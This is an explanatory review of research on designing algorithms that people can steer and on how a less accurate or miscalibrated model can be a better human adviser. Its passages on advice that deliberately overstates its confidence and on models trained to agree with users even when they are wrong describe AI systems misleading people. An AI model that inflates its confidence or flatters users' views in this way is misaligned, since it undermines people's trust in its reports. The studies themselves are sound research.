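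But a better interface has limits. Some preferences, such as what is politically acceptable, are hard to write as constraints. People may also want more than is possible. In school zoning, according to *Optimization Meets Participation*, imposing all the ideal constraints often leaves no feasible plan, so somebody has to decide which ones to relax. And some fast algorithms work only for a narrow type of problem. A route planner can easily avoid a closed road, but finding the shortest route is much harder when there is a limit on total tolls.

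Solving again also doesn't remove the dependence between parts of a plan. A user who has already prepared for B and C may want to keep C when B becomes impossible. The user can add that constraint too, but the best plan is then C and D, worth 11, the same as the patch made by hand.

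## How can an algorithm be built so that people can steer it?

A simple way to steer an algorithm is to keep one item in a plan fixed while the computer replans everything else. *Human-Guided Search* (Klau, Lesh and colleagues, 2003) describes a general method based on this idea, with programs for seven problems, including delivery routes, job schedules and packing rectangles. The user sees the current plan and can change it by hand, start or stop a search for a better one, or go back to an earlier plan.

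### Fixing part of a plan

Users guide the search by giving each element of the plan, such as a customer on a route, a high, medium or low mobility. Each move the computer makes operates on one high-mobility element and may shift others as a side effect, but it must not shift any low-mobility element. Medium-mobility elements therefore move only when a high-mobility element displaces them.

Suppose a plan is a row of seven elements, and the only move is to swap two neighbours. The user gives element 3 low mobility, elements 5 and 6 medium mobility, and the other four high mobility. Element 3 stays in place and splits the row in two. Elements 5 and 6 can move, but they can't swap with each other, so their order never changes.

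Klau and colleagues state that this leaves 12 orderings instead of 5,040. Their rule seems to leave 24 if the row starts in numerical order, because the last four elements have 12 orderings and elements 1 and 2 can swap. Either way, three settings remove more than 99% of the orderings.

### A search that people can follow

Mobilities work with several search methods. The most successful in the user tests was a version of tabu search, which goes from plan to plan in small steps and temporarily forbids some moves so that it doesn't go in circles. It repeats these steps until the user stops it:

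1. The program tries every move that the mobilities allow and makes the one that leads to the best plan. It does this even if the new plan is worse than the current one, because otherwise it would get stuck at the first plan that no single move improves.
2. If the new plan is the best so far, the program saves it, restores the user's original mobilities and returns to step 1.
3. If not, it sets the high-mobility elements that have just moved to medium for a fixed number of rounds. This prevents it from immediately undoing the move.
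4. It then checks whether the search keeps changing the same few elements. If so, it sets those elements to medium for one round, so that the next move has to involve neglected ones.

In an earlier version, the program scored each move by adding a bonus for variety to the move's effect on the plan, and the user set the weight of the bonus. Users had trouble understanding and using this weight, which isn't surprising, since they had to decide how many undelivered packages to accept for a more varied search.

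Klau and colleagues replaced the weight with a minimum diversity, between 0 and 1, that the user sets. The program lists the elements from most to least frequently changed, and an element's diversity is its position divided by the length of the list. In a list of 100, the most frequently changed element scores 0.01 and the least frequently changed scores 1. When the average diversity for recent moves falls below the minimum, step 4 freezes the elements that score below that minimum.

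Users understood this setting easily in training sessions. The search also works by changing mobilities, so the screen can show what it is doing in the colours users already know. Klau and colleagues don't report whether the simpler rule makes the search any worse when no one is steering it.

### What guidance added

Four students, each with two to four hours of training, tested the system on two tasks. One was to deliver as many packages as possible within a maximum distance, and the other was to rearrange a network diagram so that as few lines as possible crossed. On average, unguided tabu search took 61 minutes on deliveries and 79 minutes on diagrams to match the results of ten minutes of guided search.

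The results varied widely around the averages. The table shows how often ten minutes of guided search beat a longer unguided run, out of 20 trials per task.

| Length of unguided run | Deliveries: guided better / worse | Diagrams: guided better / worse / tied |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 16 / 4 | 14 / 3 / 3 |
| 20 minutes | 10 / 10 | 11 / 6 / 3 |
| 60 minutes | 8 / 12 | 10 / 8 / 2 |
| 150 minutes | 4 / 16 | 9 / 9 / 2 |

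On deliveries, the computer alone had beaten half of the guided results after 20 minutes and most of them after an hour. On diagrams, guided search and the computer alone were still even after two and a half hours, although guided search lost by larger margins. Some students did consistently better than others, and because there were only four, the averages could depend heavily on who took part.

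In the packing experiment, the task was to fit 49 to 97 rectangles into the smallest possible strip. After two hours, the computer's packings were on average 3.3% to 4.3% larger than the optimum. Users then got one percentage point closer to the optimum on all 15 problems, in about 15 minutes on average. They froze regions that were already tightly packed and set the computer to work on the rest. However, users had a target score, and there was only one trial per problem.

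People helped much less with a simplified protein-folding problem. They found the search hard to guide, perhaps because the geometry is unintuitive. The program found new best solutions to the three longest test problems without guidance. People still contributed indirectly, because the researchers had invented the program's moves while trying to make solutions easier to edit by hand.

### What faster computers change

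These comparisons are more than twenty years old, and computers are now much faster. If a modern machine were ten times as fast, the unguided program would need about six and eight minutes instead of 61 and 79. Guided search would speed up less, because only the time the user spends waiting for the computer would shrink. The case for using people to help with the search itself is therefore probably weaker now.

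The tests also scored plans only by the computer's objective, so they could not measure the benefit of human knowledge missing from the model. Faster solvers make that knowledge easier to use, as San Francisco's officials found with their school timetables.

*Classification of Human Enrichment and Refinement in Interactive Optimization* (Zhang, Pazour and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 28 papers in which a person supplies missing knowledge of this kind. In 21 of them, the person could only adjust numbers, such as the weights of competing goals. That is little help to a planner who learns that a supplier closes at weekends and needs to add a constraint. All 28 systems also asked the same type of question every time, whatever the user's earlier answers.

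### Choosing among near-optimal plans

Another option is to compute many good plans in advance and let people choose among them. Modelling to generate alternatives, a method from the late 1970s that has become popular in energy planning, does this by looking for plans that are nearly as cheap as the best one but as different from it as possible. Lombardi and Pfenninger (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop MGA to generate energy system design options matching stakeholder needs*, use a version that starts from the lowest possible cost, cost₀, and an acceptable margin s, such as 10%. In its simplest form, the computer then solves

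minimise Σ wᵢ · xᵢ, subject to cost(x) ≤ (1 + s) · cost₀

together with all the original technical constraints. Here xᵢ is the amount of component i in the plan, such as wind power in a particular region, and wᵢ is a penalty. The penalty is high for components that featured prominently in earlier plans, so each new solution tends to avoid them. The computer then updates the penalties and solves again.

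In the four-item example, a 10% margin would put A and D on the list along with B and C. A user who learned that B was unavailable would already have the best replacement.

Most real problems have far too many near-optimal plans to compute them all. Lombardi and Pfenninger generated 260 designs for Portugal's energy system, then tried to make the next batch more relevant to the people choosing. In their method, people pick their favourites, the program identifies features in which these differ from the average by more than 15%, and the next search favours those features. So far they have tested this only with invented preferences. Real people may be less consistent, or may like a design for reasons that aren't visible in its components.

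Computing time is another obstacle. In *Modelling to Generate Continuous Alternatives*, Jenkins (2024) notes that the method typically produces hundreds of complete solutions and needs substantial computing power, and proposes a way to generate new plans in real time. Blending existing plans can help, because in many energy models a mixture of two workable plans is also workable and costs no more than the correspondingly weighted average of their costs. This doesn't work for the knapsack problem, because combining half of one packing with half of another would mean cutting up the items.

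### A town chooses its energy system

Vågerö, van Greevenbroek and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring near-optimal energy systems with stakeholders*, computed 56,050 energy systems for Longyearbyen, an Arctic settlement that has closed its coal power plant and now burns diesel. In March 2024, 126 residents, about 5% of the population, designed their preferred system with five sliders for wind, solar, imported green fuels, heat storage and hydrogen. When a resident moved one slider, the program adjusted the range of the others so that every available combination could supply the town. The screen also showed the effects on costs, emissions, land use and other measures.

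Residents could steer the design towards what they cared about. Those who prioritised a measure generally did better on it than those who did not, with heat prices the only exception. Most chose far more solar power and hydrogen storage than the cheapest system contains, and 69% named emissions as a priority.

It is harder to judge whether the residents chose well. Their median design cost 91% more than the cheapest one, yet when asked how much extra cost was acceptable, they gave a median answer of 15%. They may not have understood the cost figure, since most spent only 5 to 20 minutes with the program. Vågerö and colleagues also suggest that some may have expected the Norwegian government, which heavily subsidises the town, to pay.

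The researchers allowed designs that cost up to 125% more than the cheapest one, so these were only loosely "near-optimal". A margin of 15% would have matched what residents said they would accept, but it would also have ruled out most of the designs they chose. Choosing the margin therefore means deciding how much say people get, and here the researchers chose it. They also left out coal and nuclear power, which some residents wanted.

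### Shortlists

Residents needed sliders to explore 56,050 plans, but when someone is choosing a diagnosis or a restaurant, the machine can offer just a few options. In *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023) study how many it should offer. The machine ranks n options and shows the top k, and the person picks one. If k is 1, the machine decides alone, and if k equals n, the person does.

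In the main model of *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, a person and a machine both rank the options imperfectly. The probability of a particular ranking is proportional to e^(−φd), where d is the number of pairs in the wrong order and φ measures accuracy. The paper proves that if the person and machine are equally accurate and make their errors independently, a shortlist of two always does better than either alone.

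The result is easiest to see with three options and φ = 1, for which the formula gives these chances of ending up with the best option:

| Who chooses | Chance of the best option |
|---|---|
| Person alone, or machine alone | 66.5% |
| Person picks from the machine's top two, ranking independently | 69.3% |
| Person picks from the machine's top two, taking its order as correct | 55.2% |

The machine's top two options include the best one 91% of the time, and leaving out the third gives the person one fewer chance to choose wrongly. The person can correct the machine when it ranks the best option second. The person will sometimes reject a correct first choice, but if their errors are independent of the machine's, the corrections outnumber these mistakes.

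The advantage can disappear if the person anchors on the machine's order, meaning that the person's own ranking shifts towards it. In the extreme case, the person takes the machine's order as the truth but makes random slips in following it. Any departure from the machine's first choice is then a random error, and the proof shows that the team always does worse than the machine alone, however accurate either of them is and however long the list. With partial anchoring, simulations with five options show that the team can still do better than either member alone if the influence is weak or the list is short.

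This suggests that designers should ask for the person's own ranking before showing the shortlist, or at least show the options in random order. But even without anchoring, a shortlist of two is risky when the machine is clearly better. If the machine's accuracy φ is 1.3 and the person's is 1, the machine alone finds the best option 74.2% of the time and the team only 71.4%. If the person's φ is 1.3 and the machine's is 1, the team does about as well as the person alone.

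### Highlighting what matters

An algorithm can also point out which facts deserve attention instead of suggesting an answer. In *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, Guo and Spiess (2026) study an algorithm that processes a complete file, such as a job application, and shows the person only a few items from it. Everything it shows is true, and the person can check it. But the choice of items also carries information, which some readers will use and others will miss.

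In a version of their example, a file contains two numbers. The first is 0 or 1, the second is 0 or 9, and all four combinations are equally likely. The algorithm may show only one number, and the reader has to estimate both. One rule is to show the first number if the sum is odd and the second if it is even. A reader who knows this rule always gets both numbers right. For example, if the algorithm shows that the first number is 0, the sum must be odd, so the second number must be 9.

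A naive reader, who doesn't ask why the algorithm showed this number, sees the 0 and guesses 4.5 for the other number, halfway between 0 and 9. The average squared error under this clever rule is 10.25, compared with 0.25 if the algorithm had always shown the second number. The gap grows without limit as the 9 becomes larger, so the best scheme for sophisticated readers can be extremely bad for naive ones. Conversely, a scheme designed for naive readers may waste most of what sophisticated readers could have inferred.

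Guo and Spiess recommend designing for naive readers, and their results on computing time support this. Finding the best scheme for sophisticated readers is NP-hard even if the algorithm shows only one fact, so no known method is fast on all large cases. For naive readers, the computer can try every small set of facts. A quicker method adds whichever fact most reduces the reader's error in the case at hand, and stops when no further fact helps.

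In a test with simulated readers and data from about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis, the quick method chose ten facts to show for each home. This cut the error by more than half compared with showing the same ten facts for every home. It also worked better than showing all 43 facts other than the price, because the algorithm could leave out facts that would have misled the reader about that home. Real readers would probably gain less, since the simulated ones knew exactly how the characteristics of homes are related.

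### Expert advice during a search

In Bayesian optimisation, a program proposes one expensive experiment after another, and a person can advise it. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* suggests letting an expert reject proposals at every step, only when the model is very uncertain, or only when several candidates look equally promising. But a program that keeps following an expert's bad advice may never find the best design.

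*HapBO* (2026) proves this with two options. Suppose they are worth 1 and 0.9, and an expert wrongly distrusts the better one, so the program multiplies that option's score by 0.5 in every round. However often the program tests the better option, that score settles near 0.5, well below the other option's 0.9. The program therefore chooses the worse option in almost every experiment and loses about 0.1 each time.

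Xu, Adachi and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Bayesian Optimisation in Collaboration with Human Experts*, avoid this by letting the data overrule the expert. Their program works in four steps:

1. It calculates two candidates for the next experiment. One depends only on the results so far, while the other also reflects which proposals the expert has accepted or rejected.
2. It drops the expert's candidate if the results already show that it can't be the best, or if its outcome is too certain for the experiment to be informative. At the recommended setting, "too certain" means less than a third as uncertain as the program's own candidate.
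3. If the expert's candidate survives, the program asks the expert to accept or reject it, unless it can already predict the answer with enough confidence. After a rejection, it looks for a new candidate.
4. It runs the experiment and updates its model.

Xu and colleagues prove a "no-harm guarantee" about regret, the total shortfall of all the experiments compared with the best possible result. With high probability, the upper limit on regret grows no faster with the number of experiments than it would without an expert, even if the expert is deliberately misleading. They also prove that the program consults the expert less and less often. In tests on battery design with human experts, it did better than earlier methods.

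"No harm" somewhat overstates this promise. Bad advice can still raise the limit by a constant factor, which is 1.25 at the recommended setting, and the limit is a poor guide to any particular search. A laboratory that can run only 20 experiments might well end up with a worse design than it would have found without the expert. *Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications* (2026) states that its own no-harm guarantee applies only in the long run. Its program reduces the expert's influence on a fixed schedule, whether the advice has been good or bad.

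Some evidence supports reducing the expert's influence over time. *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* (2026) cites an experiment by Kanarik and colleagues in which experts sped up the early part of a search, but the algorithm alone was more efficient later. This makes sense, because at the start the expert has years of experience and the algorithm has almost no data.

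*The Value of Human Expertise* (2026) offers a different kind of guarantee, for one-off decisions under uncertainty. A cautious planner chooses the plan with the best worst case. If an expert thinks the worst case is unlikely, the planner can choose a plan that guarantees more if the expert is right and somewhat less if not. The paper works out how much such a belief can improve the guarantee, and finds that the gain can be substantial when choosing routes or products to stock. The planner can also see in advance how much lower the guarantee would be if the expert is wrong.

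### Forecasts that people can adjust

Steering can also be worthwhile when people have little to add, because it makes them more willing to use the machine. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people to predict how well 20 real school pupils had done in a maths test, with a bonus for accuracy. They could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% when they could change 10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount.

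A second experiment, with 816 people online, tested how much freedom people need. When participants could not adjust the model's forecasts, 47% chose to use it. When they could adjust them by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, 71%, 71% and 68% did, which are too close to tell apart. Participants didn't use all the freedom they had. Even those limited to 2 percentiles changed forecasts by 1.33 on average.

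People who could adjust the model made more accurate forecasts than those who could not, mainly because more of them used it. Earlier research on such changes suggests that the adjustments may well have made the model's forecasts slightly worse. But if people can change a forecast by at most 2 percentiles, they can add at most 2 percentiles to its error.

In a third experiment, people first made a round of forecasts and learned how accurate they had been. Those who had been able to adjust the model were more satisfied and more willing to use it again, and a limit on adjustments led to better forecasts later. Dietvorst and colleagues also repeated the main result with a different forecasting task, and found the same insensitivity when they varied how many forecasts people could change. The original team ran these replications, so the effect could still depend on that team's methods.

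Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, list a desire for agency among the causes of people's reluctance to use algorithms, which would explain why even token control makes people more willing to use them. But this benefit depends on people being free to refuse the algorithm. If an employer can require staff to use it, and they comply, small adjustments are worth allowing only if they improve the forecasts.

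### What the designs ask and what they cost

Most of these designs sacrifice little or no standalone performance, because the machine's own best answer remains available. The options include the cheapest energy system, the shortlist includes the machine's top-ranked diagnosis, and the person can accept the forecast unadjusted. The drawbacks are that choosing takes the person's time and that they may choose something worse. The designs differ in how far they limit this second risk.

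| Design | What the person does | Standalone price | Limit on the harm from a bad choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided search | Finds weak parts of a plan and directs the search, after hours of training | Unknown for the simpler diversity rule | The program keeps the best plan found, so the main loss is time |
| Near-optimal plans | Weighs cost against other aims | None if the cheapest plan stays on the menu | The margin: 10% for Portugal, 125% for Longyearbyen |
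| Shortlist | Ranks a few options independently | None | Only the quality of the options listed |
| Highlighted facts | Makes the whole judgement | Not defined, as the machine gives no answer | None |
| Expert-guided experiments | Accepts or rejects proposals, less often over time | None if the program uses only its own candidates | Long-run regret limit up to 1.25 times as high |
| Adjustable forecast | Makes small corrections | None | The maximum adjustment, such as 2 percentiles |

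Tight limits are attractive when the machine's objective is sound and people mostly add noise, but less so when people have important information that the machine lacks. The limits block large corrections as well as large mistakes. For example, a forecaster who knows that a pupil was seriously ill on the day of the test may have good reason to lower the forecast by 30 percentiles, but can lower it by only two.

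## How can a more accurate model be a worse adviser?

Sliders, shortlists and adjustable forecasts keep the machine's best answer but change what people can do with it. Designers can also change the machine itself, and the version that helps people most may be less accurate. One reason is that a model's extra accuracy can come from cases in which nobody uses its answer.

### Accept the answer or solve the case

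Bansal and colleagues model a person who sees the machine's answer and its confidence, then either accepts the answer unchecked or ignores it and solves the case alone. A correct decision earns 1 point and a wrong one loses β points. Solving the case alone subtracts a further λ points for effort.

| | Decision correct | Decision wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 1 | −β |
| Solve | 1 − λ | −β − λ |

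The person solves a share a of cases correctly. If the machine is calibrated and has confidence p, accepting earns p − (1 − p)β on average, and solving earns a − (1 − a)β − λ. The two are equal when p reaches the threshold

c = a − λ/(1 + β)

A rational person accepts at or above c and solves below it. The threshold falls when solving takes more effort, and it rises towards a when mistakes cost more. The team's average utility on a case is then

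- (1 + β)p − β, if p is at least c
- (1 + β)a − β − λ, if p is below c

The second line does not contain p, because below the threshold the person does the task alone. The machine's accuracy there does not affect the result.

Suppose the person is always right (a = 1), but loses half a point for solving a case (λ = 0.5) and one point for a mistake (β = 1). The threshold is then 0.75. Solving a case scores 0.5, while accepting an answer with 90% confidence scores 0.8 on average. Two calibrated models each advise on 100 cases.

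| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with 90% confidence | 60 | 75 |
| Other cases | 40 with 70% confidence | 25 with 50% confidence |
| Accuracy of the model alone | 82% | 80% |
| Cases the person solves | 40 | 25 |
| Wrong decisions by the team | 6 | 7.5 |
| Team utility per case | 0.68 | 0.725 |

Model 2 is less accurate than Model 1 but gives the team higher utility. It also leads to slightly more wrong decisions, so its whole advantage is saved effort. The person solves 15 fewer cases, which saves 7.5 points, while the 1.5 additional mistakes lose 3 points. An employer who counts only correct decisions should prefer Model 1.

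The ranking also depends on how accurate the person is. Someone who solves only 80% of cases correctly has a threshold of 0.55, and so accepts Model 1's 70% answers as well. The team then earns 0.64 with Model 1 and 0.625 with Model 2, so the more accurate model is again the better adviser.

### Training a model for the team

Bansal and colleagues tried to train models for team utility on two artificial datasets and four real ones about credit lending, credit risk, reoffending and deaths in hospital. On each dataset they trained a linear model and a small neural network, first in the usual way and then for the team. Instead of human participants, they used a simulated person who followed the threshold rule exactly and was always right in the main runs.

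Expected utility, the training objective, rose in 10 of the 12 comparisons, by up to 0.10. The payoff from actual outcomes rose in only three, all on artificial data, and fell in all eight comparisons on real datasets.

Bansal and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch, familiar in machine learning, between what a model trains on and how researchers evaluate it. The mismatch may have arisen because their training score credits an accepted answer with the probability that the model gave to the truth. If a model has 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time, its credit is 0.8 in four cases out of five and 0.2 in the fifth, an average of 0.68. Accepting then appears to be worth 0.36 points, less than the 0.5 from solving, although it really earns 0.6. Training can therefore raise the score by pushing the model's confidence to 100%, or by lowering it enough that the person solves the case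 instead.

On credit risk and reoffending, retraining seems to have followed the second route. The simulated person solved essentially every case without the model's help and earned 0.5. The original models had a training score of 0.47 to 0.49, so this counted as an improvement, but the person had actually been earning 0.52 to 0.575 with their help.

The flat part of the objective also made training difficult. A newly initialised model is unsure about most cases, and while its confidence stays below the threshold, small changes to the model don't affect team utility. Training then stalls because there is no direction in which to adjust the model. The researchers avoided this by starting from the fully trained accurate model.

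They also simplified each dataset to two features and searched all linear models exhaustively. The mismatch remained, so stalled training can't explain it. When they searched directly for the best actual payoff, they did find better models for the team, but on new data from the four real problems the change ranged from −0.016 to +0.007. The trade-off between accuracy and team utility therefore exists in principle, but these experiments give little reason to expect a large gain from exploiting it this way.

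On one artificial dataset, correcting the model's confidence would have helped more than retraining it. The ordinary neural network was right every time, but it was so often unsure that the simulated person still solved many cases themselves. Retraining raised the actual payoff from 0.854 to 0.911 but lowered accuracy by ten percentage points. The payoff would have been 1 if the original network had stated full confidence.

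### Confidence as people read it

Real people apply a threshold to a percentage less neatly than the simulated person does. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) asked whether advice might work better if it overstated its confidence. Their participants answered two-choice questions about the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, sarcasm in online comments and people's incomes. They marked their answer and confidence on a slider, saw the advice on the same slider and could then adjust their mark. The "AI" advice was really the average answer of earlier participants, which was roughly calibrated.

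People moved their mark only about half the time. From 246 participants' responses, the researchers trained one small neural network to predict whether a person would react to advice and another to predict by how much. They then looked for the distortion of confidence that would most improve the predicted final answers. It had the form

stated log-odds = k × true log-odds + m

where the log-odds of an answer with probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A larger k stretches the differences between confident and unconfident advice, and m sets a minimum. With m = 1, for example, the stated confidence never falls below 73%. The recommended answer stays the same, so the machine's own accuracy does too.

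In a new experiment with 50 Americans per task, about half saw the exaggerated version. *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022), an account by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that this raised accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points, depending on the task. Among British participants, the gain was 8.5 points on paintings and 1.7 on cities. The gain across both countries combined was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

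Exaggeration makes people take more good advice and more bad advice, so it helps when the machine is usually right in a disagreement. On paintings, people alone were right 64% of the time and the advice 90%. If their errors were independent, the advice was right in about 84% of disagreements. On sarcasm, people were right 73% of the time and the advice 78%, which under the same assumption makes the advice right in only about 57% of disagreements. This fits the finding that exaggeration helped more on the tasks with more accurate advice. Exaggeration would therefore do harm if the person were the better judge.

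Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead users and say it is not suitable for practical use. Their participants also never found out which answers were right. People who found out would probably learn to discount the inflated numbers, and the designer would then have to inflate them further.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from exaggeration. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 beginners estimated the probability that a white blood cell was cancerous. They practised with a model that was right 94% of the time, then took a test without it. One group saw the model's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy. Another saw calibrated probabilities, mostly below 10% or above 90%, and a third saw only its yes-or-no answers.

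Only the cautious version improved people's own calibration. Their calibration error, where 0 is perfect, fell from about 0.063 to 0.041, while the other groups' hardly changed. The beginners had been giving near-certain answers almost half the time despite being right only about 70% of the time, so they needed a cautious example. Those who used the cautious version became less sure in general but did not learn which cells to be less sure about, and their accuracy improved no more clearly than the other groups'.

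Overstated confidence thus improved the decisions people made with the machine's help, while understated confidence improved their judgement after the machine was removed. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but a single display may well be unable to achieve both effects. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* recommends keeping the true probability available and disclosing any adjustment.

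### Why calibration is not enough

Even a person who takes every percentage at face value can have trouble using calibrated advice. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) attributes this to the person's own information. Suppose a doctor should treat anyone whose risk of a disease exceeds 35%. The doctor forms an impression of each patient, then sees the machine's estimate.

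| Machine's estimate | Doctor thinks disease unlikely | Doctor thinks disease likely |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20 of 50 patients ill (40%) | 20 of 50 patients ill (40%) |
| 60% | 15 of 50 patients ill (30%) | 45 of 50 patients ill (90%) |

The machine is perfectly calibrated, since 40 of the first 100 patients are ill and 60 of the second 100. The doctor's impression is also useful. But the best rule is to treat everyone except when the machine's estimate is 60% and the doctor doubts that the patient is ill. A doctor with doubts should therefore treat a patient at 40% but not at 60%. Hardly anyone would discover this rule, because people reasonably assume that a higher estimate is a stronger reason to treat.

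Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that infinitely many decision problems have this structure. It can arise even if the machine's estimate is exactly right given everything the machine can observe, so a better model of the same data would not remove it.

Their remedy is to ask for the doctor's impression first and calibrate the machine separately for each one, a form of multicalibration. In the example, the screen would then show 40%, 40%, 30% or 90%, and "treat above 35%" would be the right rule. A weaker condition, human alignment, is enough. It requires that the true risk never fall when the machine's confidence and the person's confidence both rise or stay the same. An optimal rule then exists under which more confidence never makes the person less willing to act. If the condition holds only approximately, the best such rule is close to optimal. The theorem does not guarantee that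 people will find such a rule.

*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) tested the idea in a card game with 703 people. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red, and could revise the guess after seeing a calibrated estimate. The study varied alignment by biasing which cards each group saw. Players whose first guess was not the best one switched to it at least 15 percentage points more often in the better-aligned groups than in the worst-aligned group.

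These groups had seen different samples of cards, though, so they may have differed in more than alignment. A cleaner comparison kept the worst-aligned group's biased cards and recalibrated only the machine. This cut the largest alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12 and improved final guesses by about two points. The evidence of any improvement was weak for players whose first guess was wrong.

Recalibration also requires the person to report how confident they are. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that combine a model's probabilities with a person's answer, given without a confidence. A doctor who is 51% sure and one who is 99% sure may both answer "ill", so the program receives the same input from both. The paper proves that the combined estimate can keep the model's calibration but generally loses the person's. It also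 cites an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which confidence scores helped people whether or not the scores were calibrated, so it is still uncertain how much calibration matters in practice.

### Agreeing and correcting

People also judge an adviser by how often it agrees with them, particularly when they feel sure. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* builds this into a model of the person. When people are confident, they keep their own answer. When they are unsure, they follow the machine with probability r, which equals the share of the confident cases on which the machine agreed with them. If the machine is right on a share p of the unsure cases and the person on a share h, the team's accuracy on those cases is

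r · p + (1 − r) · h

Suppose a person is confident in half of all cases, and is right in 90% of those and 50% of the rest. Machine A is always right when the person is confident, so its answer differs from theirs in 10% of those cases. Machine B always gives the same answer as the person in those cases, even when the person is wrong. Both machines are right in 80% of the cases where the person is unsure.

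| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 90% | 85% |
| Chance that an unsure person follows it | 90% | 100% |
| Team accuracy, unsure cases | 77% | 80% |
| Team accuracy, all cases | 83.5% | 85% |

Machine A's corrections are all justified, but the person ignores them and trusts the machine less afterwards. This result depends heavily on the assumption that confident people never accept corrections. If they accepted more than 30% of Machine A's, it would be the better adviser. Berger and colleagues found that people accepted 34% of correct contrary advice overall. The rate is presumably lower when people feel sure, but 34% is close enough to 30% that it remains unclear which machine is the better adviser.

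It can be hard to train a single model both to agree with people and to correct them. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* proves that if the two goals conflict, each further gain in agreement reduces accuracy on the cases where people are unsure, and the reduction grows as the model nears maximum agreement. The paper therefore trains one model to predict the person's own answers, mainly from cases where people are confident, and another to predict the correct answers, mainly from cases where people are unsure. For each new case, the system shows the advice of whichever model is more confident, so it does not need a measure of the person's confidence.

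The main test used pictures of five everyday objects, which people recognise easily, and five dog breeds, which they often confuse. The researchers used 4,644 human judgements of 500 pictures to simulate a person's answers and confidence, and this simulated person followed the rule above. Working alone, the simulated person was right 65.1% of the time.

| Machine | Accuracy alone | Team accuracy |
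|---|---|---|
| Trained for its own accuracy | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Trained to agree | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Trained to correct | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| One model trained for the team | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Switching between two models | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The reported gain of up to 9% is relative, and corresponds to a rise of six percentage points, from 69.1% to 75.1%. It is weak evidence that a less accurate machine can be a better adviser, because the switching system is also by far the most accurate machine in the table and would have done even better without the person. The researchers also stopped training the models at about human-level accuracy, to leave the person something to contribute, so a fully trained single model might have closed much of the gap.

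The single model trained for the team is a better illustration. It was 4.9 points less accurate than the standard model but improved the team's performance by 1.8 points. No real person saw the advice, so even this result shows only that the method works on people who behave as assumed.

In a second simulation, of college admissions, the gain from switching models was largest when confident and unsure cases were about equally common and called for very different rules. The gain was smaller, but did not disappear, when the system sometimes chose the wrong model.

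### Choosing which errors to make

Two machines can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes, and some mistakes are easier for people to catch. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 58 players of Stall Catchers, an online game that supports Alzheimer's research. Players watch a video of a blood vessel in a mouse's brain and decide whether the blood is flowing or stalled. Before getting help, they recognised 75% of the flowing vessels but only 57% of the stalled ones.

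Each player then worked with one of three simulated assistants, all right 75% of the time. The first was equally good at both kinds of vessel. The second recognised 95% of flowing vessels and 55% of stalled ones, and the third recognised 55% of flowing vessels and 95% of stalled ones. The third should suit these players best, because it finds the stalls they miss, and its false alarms are on flowing vessels, which they recognise well.

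On average, help raised players' accuracy from 66% to 73%, with no significant difference between the assistants. The differences showed up when the researchers grouped players by skill:

- The weakest players, at 51% alone, reached 67% and improved with every assistant.
- The strongest, at 88% alone, stayed at 88%.
- Those in the middle rose from 70% to 80% with the assistant that was good at finding stalls. With the other two they gained about four points, which could have been chance.

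Players rejected about two-thirds of the wrong advice from the stall-finding assistant, compared with about half from the one that was good at flowing vessels. They did this even though most wrongly thought that their assistant made both kinds of error equally often. But only eight middling players used the stall-finding assistant, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

The three assistants were equally accurate only because half the videos in the experiment showed stalls. In the ordinary game, flowing vessels are four times as common as stalled ones, so the stall-finding assistant would be right 63% of the time and the one that is good at recognising flowing vessels 87%. A developer who chose by accuracy would pick the second. The experiment doesn't show whether that would be a mistake, because players in the ordinary game would face many more false alarms than they did in the test.

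### Can extra information hurt?

In theory, a person who uses information perfectly can never lose by getting more of it, since they can always ignore it. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, make this precise. They define the value of a machine's output to a person as the largest reduction in expected loss that it allows, beyond what the person could achieve alone. This value is never negative. For common measures of loss, such as squared error, they prove that

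benefit of the machine = value of what it adds − cost of using it imperfectly

A machine can therefore make decisions worse only through the second term, so an accurate machine seems unlikely to be a bad adviser to a competent person. However, the theorem compares having a machine with not having one, so it does not show that the more accurate of two machines is the better adviser.

A less accurate machine can be more useful to a doctor if its output is more informative. Suppose 1 in 1,000 patients has a disease. A machine that calls everyone healthy is 99.9% accurate but gives the doctor no information about who is ill. Amin and colleagues describe a machine that flags 70% of ill patients and 1% of healthy ones, which makes it only 99.0% accurate. A flag from this machine raises a patient's risk to just 6.5%, which may be too low to justify treatment. But if a doctor with the same error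 rates independently suspects the disease too, the risk is 83.1%.

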